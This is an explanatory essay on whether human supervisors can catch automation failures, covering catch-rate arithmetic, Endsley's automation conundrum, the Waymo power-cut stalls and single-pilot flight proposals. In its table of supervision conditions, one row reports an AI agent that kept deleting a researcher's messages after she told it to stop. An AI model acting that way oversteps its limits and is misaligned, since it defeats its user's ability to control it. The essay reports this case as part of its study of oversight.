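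The power to stop a system can be useful even if the supervisor doesn't watch every case closely. A manager who sees complaints double in a week can suspend the software while somebody investigates, and may have days to decide. For this to work, the law or the employer has to protect people who stop a system that turns out to have been working properly. A supervisor who loses their bonus for every mistaken stop has a strong reason not to use the power.

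## Arguments over whether human supervision can work

A law can give supervisors the power to stop a machine, but they still have to notice when to use it. Sceptics doubt that people can do this for any machine good enough to be worth supervising. Their argument, much of which goes back to Bainbridge, has four steps:

1. People are bad at noticing rare failures.
2. Better machines fail less often.
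3. People who rarely meet a failure are not ready to handle one.
4. So the human backup gets weaker as the machine improves.

Some sceptics conclude that supervision cannot work.

There is good evidence that people miss rare failures when they have other things to do. But in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, most people noticed a single failure when watching was their only task, so a supervisor's other work matters as well as how rare failures are.

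Better machines fail less often at the same work, but companies tend to give them harder work. Tesla's driver assistance moved from highways to city streets, where more can go wrong. One team can also supervise many machines, so failures that are very rare for each machine can be ordinary for the staff. If each of 1,000 cars needs help once in 10,000 hours, a control room that serves them all gets a request every ten hours on average.

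People can also practise for failures they seldom meet, as airline pilots do in simulators, though the practice needs to be varied.

Laboratory studies of students support the claim that human supervisors become weaker backups, but whether it applies to professionals is still disputed. Even if the claim is true, a weaker backup may be worth having. A supervisor who catches half of a machine's failures prevents half of the accidents those failures would have caused, provided the supervisor does not cause others by intervening when nothing is wrong. But a company that relied on this supervisor while promising the public a 99% catch rate would be selling a dangerous product.

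### When a better machine makes the system less safe

A simple model shows how much weakening matters:

uncaught failures = machine's failure rate × share of failures the person misses

Suppose engineers improve a machine so that it fails once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 1,000, but its supervisor then catches only half of its failures. Whether fewer failures go uncaught than before depends on what share the supervisor used to catch.

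| | Machine fails | Person catches | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good supervisor, old machine | 1 in 1,000 hours | 90% | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Same supervisor, new machine | 1 in 10,000 hours | 50% | 1 in 20,000 hours |
| Excellent supervisor, old machine | 1 in 1,000 hours | 99% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Same supervisor, new machine | 1 in 10,000 hours | 50% | 1 in 20,000 hours |

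For the fairly good supervisor, uncaught failures halve. For the excellent one, they rise fivefold, although the machine is ten times as reliable.

The system gets safer as long as the share of failures the supervisor misses grows by a smaller factor than the machine's reliability. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, a supervisor who used to miss 1% of failures can miss up to 10% before the system becomes more dangerous. If the supervisor already missed more than 10%, the system gets safer even if they now miss every failure. The sceptical argument is therefore most worrying where supervision used to be excellent, as may be the case in airline cockpits.

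The catch rate, or the share of a machine's errors that its supervisor catches, can fall even when the supervisor has not become worse. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 10,000 hours, nine obvious and one subtle. The supervisor catches all the obvious errors and has an even chance of catching the subtle one, so the catch rate is 95% on average. If engineers then remove the nine obvious errors, the catch rate falls to 50%, although the supervisor is as good as before and the expected number of uncaught errors has not changed.

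To use the model on a real system, a company would need four kinds of data:

- how often the machine fails, including failures that a person corrected
- what share of those failures people miss, measured when failures are as rare as they are in normal use
- how much harm each kind of failure does
- how often people cause harm by intervening unnecessarily.

Logs of human interventions are not enough to measure how often supervisors catch failures. If a company records 99 interventions and one crash, its supervisors seem to catch 99% of failures. But if it replays the interventions in simulation and finds that only nine of them prevented a crash, there were ten real failures and the catch rate was 90%. In the table, the difference between those two rates determines whether the system gets better or worse with the new machine.

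Measuring how often supervisors catch a machine's failures takes a lot of use. Estimating a 50% catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 failures, or nearly a million hours of use if the machine fails once every 10,000 hours. Large carmakers have that much driving. Ford's cars, for example, have driven a billion hands-free miles, which is more than 10 million hours. But each software update can change the failure rate and the kinds of failure, and then the count has to start again.

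### Endsley's automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, who devised the three levels of situation awareness, argued in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that as engineers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. She considered a system more automated if its automation performs more functions, runs for longer, works at a higher level or covers a longer sequence of tasks.

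The conundrum gives the direction of the change but not its size. It is compatible with both halves of the table, so a designer cannot use it to predict whether the next improvement will make the whole system safer. Endsley also limited its scope. According to *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release about her paper, she concluded that the conundrum would undermine safety "in many applications" for as long as success depended on human oversight.

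Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) adds a reason why supervisors may not make up for their own weakness. People who know they have lost track of a situation usually become cautious and look for more information, but people judge their own situation awareness badly. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and how they did on objective tests. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Endsley suggests that both can be true, because a driver may see more at times, when steering no longer takes up attention, and much less at other times, without being able to tell the difference.

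She thinks AI is harder to supervise than older automation. People cannot inspect the rules of a system that learned from data, so they have to guess its limits from experience, and those limits may change when the system does. People also tend to start from an AI's recommendation and look for evidence that fits it. An AI that answers in fluent prose may leave out the clues people use to judge information, such as its source, its age and whether other sources conflict with it.

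Endsley proposes that designers give people a meaningful part of the work, show what the system perceives and how confident it is, make it request help when it reaches its limits, test people and AI together before release, and provide refresher training when the AI changes. She cites two meta-analyses in which more transparent automation improved situation awareness, but US Army aviators in Vogl's experiment understood less with explanatory displays. Making AI recognise its own limits may be the most valuable of her proposals and the hardest to achieve, because a system that could always detect its own errors would need much less supervision.

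She expects people to remain necessary because "artificial intelligence is still not that intelligent", but that was a judgement about the systems of 2023 and may not stay true. If a machine becomes reliable enough to be safe without human intervention, the conundrum stops mattering for that task. Until then, it matters more with each improvement. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she said that people who only monitor AI find it hardest to concentrate when the system is working well. She also distinguished high-risk uses from low-risk ones such as film recommendations, where people can live with a mistake.

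### Remedies that make the problem bigger

Endsley would improve supervision with better displays, training and tests. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, who had earlier called complacency a folk model, are more doubtful about such remedies. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024), they look for "ironies" in training, procedures, design and automation, meaning solutions that enlarge the problems they were supposed to solve.

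They argue that all four remedies treat people as unreliable parts and try to make them work more uniformly. But designers cannot foresee every situation, and people handle the unforeseen ones by varying how they work. A procedure, for example, covers the situations its writer imagined. In others, departing from it can be safer than following it, although investigators often blame accidents on people who departed from procedures.

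Richard Cook and David Woods (1996) studied anaesthetists who had received a new computerised monitor for heart surgery. The staff made the monitor usable by working around its design. Before each operation, they took many steps to rearrange its display so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen.

Designers imagine a worker who follows the rules most of the time and improvises as soon as they fail, as Uber expected its safety driver to do.

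The model of uncaught failures counts only what people do after a machine has failed, so it misses the failures that the anaesthetists prevented. Those failures would not appear in a log of interventions either. A hospital that removed the anaesthetists might find that its machine failed much more often than it had seemed to.

Hollnagel and Dekker do not explain how to tell in advance which departures from procedure are useful and which are dangerous, such as watching television at the wheel. Their paper has no new data, and its main practical suggestion is to ask workers what gets in their way and what is the stupidest thing they have to do to make a system work. Asking would be inexpensive and would probably expose many bad designs, but it cannot give a driver more time to brake.

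### Relying less on a last-second rescue

Designers who accept some of the sceptical argument have several ways to reduce their dependence on a person who must suddenly take over.

| Approach | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the person active | Does part of the task throughout | Gives up some of the machine's advantage |
| Have the machine reach a safe state alone | Nothing during the emergency | A safe state must exist and be within reach |
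| Use remote staff as advisers | Answers the machine's questions while it stays in control | Staff can be too few, and connections can fail |
| Add an independent machine check | Nothing, or reviews what the check finds | Both machines may miss the same things |

Keeping the person active has more laboratory evidence behind it than any other approach, but it suits tasks that people still do about as well as the machine. If a car steers much better than its driver, having the driver do more of the steering makes routine driving slightly worse in order to improve the driver's response to rare failures.

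Using software to supervise a machine avoids the boredom and loss of practice that affect people when little goes wrong. It helps most if the software's errors are unrelated to the machine's. Suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 hours and a second system catches 90% of its failures. If the second system is equally likely to miss any kind of failure, uncaught failures happen once in 100,000 hours. But if 30% of the failures involve something neither system can detect, and the second system catches 90% of the rest, it misses 37% in total, and uncaught failures happen once in about 27,000 hours.

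Volvo's emergency braking did not depend on Uber's software and would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg, but Ford's emergency braking had the same trouble with stationary vehicles as BlueCruise.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis combine the second and third approaches. Nobody in the car can take over, so the car has to reach a safe state on its own, as a Level 3 car does in a minimum risk manoeuvre. Waymo also employs fleet response agents, who answer queries that cars send in confusing situations. These agents do not have to brake within two seconds, so the research on vigilance and takeover times hardly applies to them, but they can still receive more queries than they can answer.

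On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

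San Francisco officials gave more detail at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transport agency, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City staff also complained that Waymo was slow to answer them, taking almost an hour in one case.

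A remote team that looks generously staffed can fail when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours, and each request takes an agent one minute. Ten agents can handle 600 requests an hour and normally get 100. If a power cut makes every car need help within the same few minutes, the agents take 100 minutes to reach the last one. The normal load doesn't reflect this risk because it comes from cars that run into trouble independently.

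These figures are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). Requiring companies to report that ratio and their longest waiting times would be a modest start.

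Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises other possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Companies may prioritize requests badly, which would make delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have to free one car before answers to the rest could help. If the power cut had also brought down the mobile network, the cars would have had no help at all.

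Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for advice has reached a safe state. If a human driver would not stop there, he argues, the car is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it still depends on a person. He wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe outcome. The 40-minute ambulance delay strongly supports this, since stopping protected the robotaxi's passengers but put somebody else in danger.

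Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer questions. This would relieve the staff, but it also removes a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. The safety of this change depends on how often agents' answers differed from what the cars would have done on their own. If agents almost always confirmed the car's choice, the check mostly caused delay. Waymo can find out how often they differed and should publish the figure.

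### Flying with one pilot awake

An aircraft cannot pull over, so it is much harder to remove the person as the emergency safeguard. Manufacturers have nonetheless proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, so that airlines would need fewer pilots. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

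Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on earlier research, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They found several problems:

- **Fatigue.** In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also said they were bored.
- **Waking up.** People think less clearly just after waking, for up to 35 minutes according to earlier studies. Many pilots found it unrealistic to stay out of an emergency for a fixed period after waking.
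- **No colleague to catch mistakes.** One pilot dealing with a passenger's medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the error only after the second pilot had returned.
- **Incapacity.** If the pilot at the controls falls ill, something has to notice. No single instrument could detect every form of incapacity.

Loss of cabin pressure would be especially dangerous. At 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds after a sudden loss of pressure. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time. Other emergencies allow minutes, but that may still be too little time. Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, so a pilot who needed ten minutes to wake up properly could not have helped.

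Some evidence was more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire just as well after a period with one pilot alone as they did without such a period. But the sleeping pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, though for less than three minutes, and the experiment had few participants. Today's two-pilot flights are also an imperfect standard. European rules let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, and many pilots in the survey said they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. The proposal would extend the time alone to between two and two and a half hours.

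EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not prove that the proposal is more dangerous, because manufacturers had not given the researchers enough detail about the equipment they planned to add for them to judge how well it would work. EASA decided that new cockpit technology, such as systems that monitor pilots' alertness, should first be proven on flights with two pilots. This order is sensible because the second pilot is still there if the technology fails, and each flight adds evidence about how often it does.

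National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will no longer let one pilot fly certain business jets certified for two. When flown by one pilot, these jets had accidents about twice as often as Citations that were also flown by one pilot but certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. The comparison suggests that flying alone is riskier in a cockpit designed for two people. But the FAA also found improper training and falsified records among the organisations holding exemptions, so poorly prepared pilots may explain part of the difference.

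### Conditions for workable supervision

Supervision has tended to work where five conditions held, and to fail where at least one was missing.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Crews who lost their airspeed readings in steady cruise before Air France 447 and landed safely | Uber's operator, whose car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
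| Visible failures | Casner's pilots, who noticed 47 of 48 instrument faults | The Asiana crew, who did not realise that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed |
| Practice | Airline pilots facing emergencies in the form they had rehearsed | The same pilots when similar emergencies came unexpectedly |
| Authority and working controls | Waymo's staff, who could suspend the whole service | The researcher whose AI agent kept deleting her messages after she told it to stop |
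| Manageable load | Airport screeners with a low or average workload, whose hit rate held steady for an hour | Waymo's remote agents during the power cut |

These five conditions come from comparing cases, and no experiment has varied them all, so nobody knows how well one can make up for a lack of another. More time probably helps a supervisor with poor visibility, who can use it to investigate, but it does little for one without working controls.

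Improving the machine affects the five conditions differently. It gives supervisors less practice on the job and may leave only the failures that are hardest to see. It need not reduce their time or authority, which depend mostly on design and on the employer. An airline or a robotaxi company can therefore keep supervision workable for longer by spending some of its savings from automation on training and staff.

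Companies can test most of these conditions before launch by planting realistic failures. They have to test supervisors' workload under the worst conditions they can foresee, such as the whole fleet requesting help at once.
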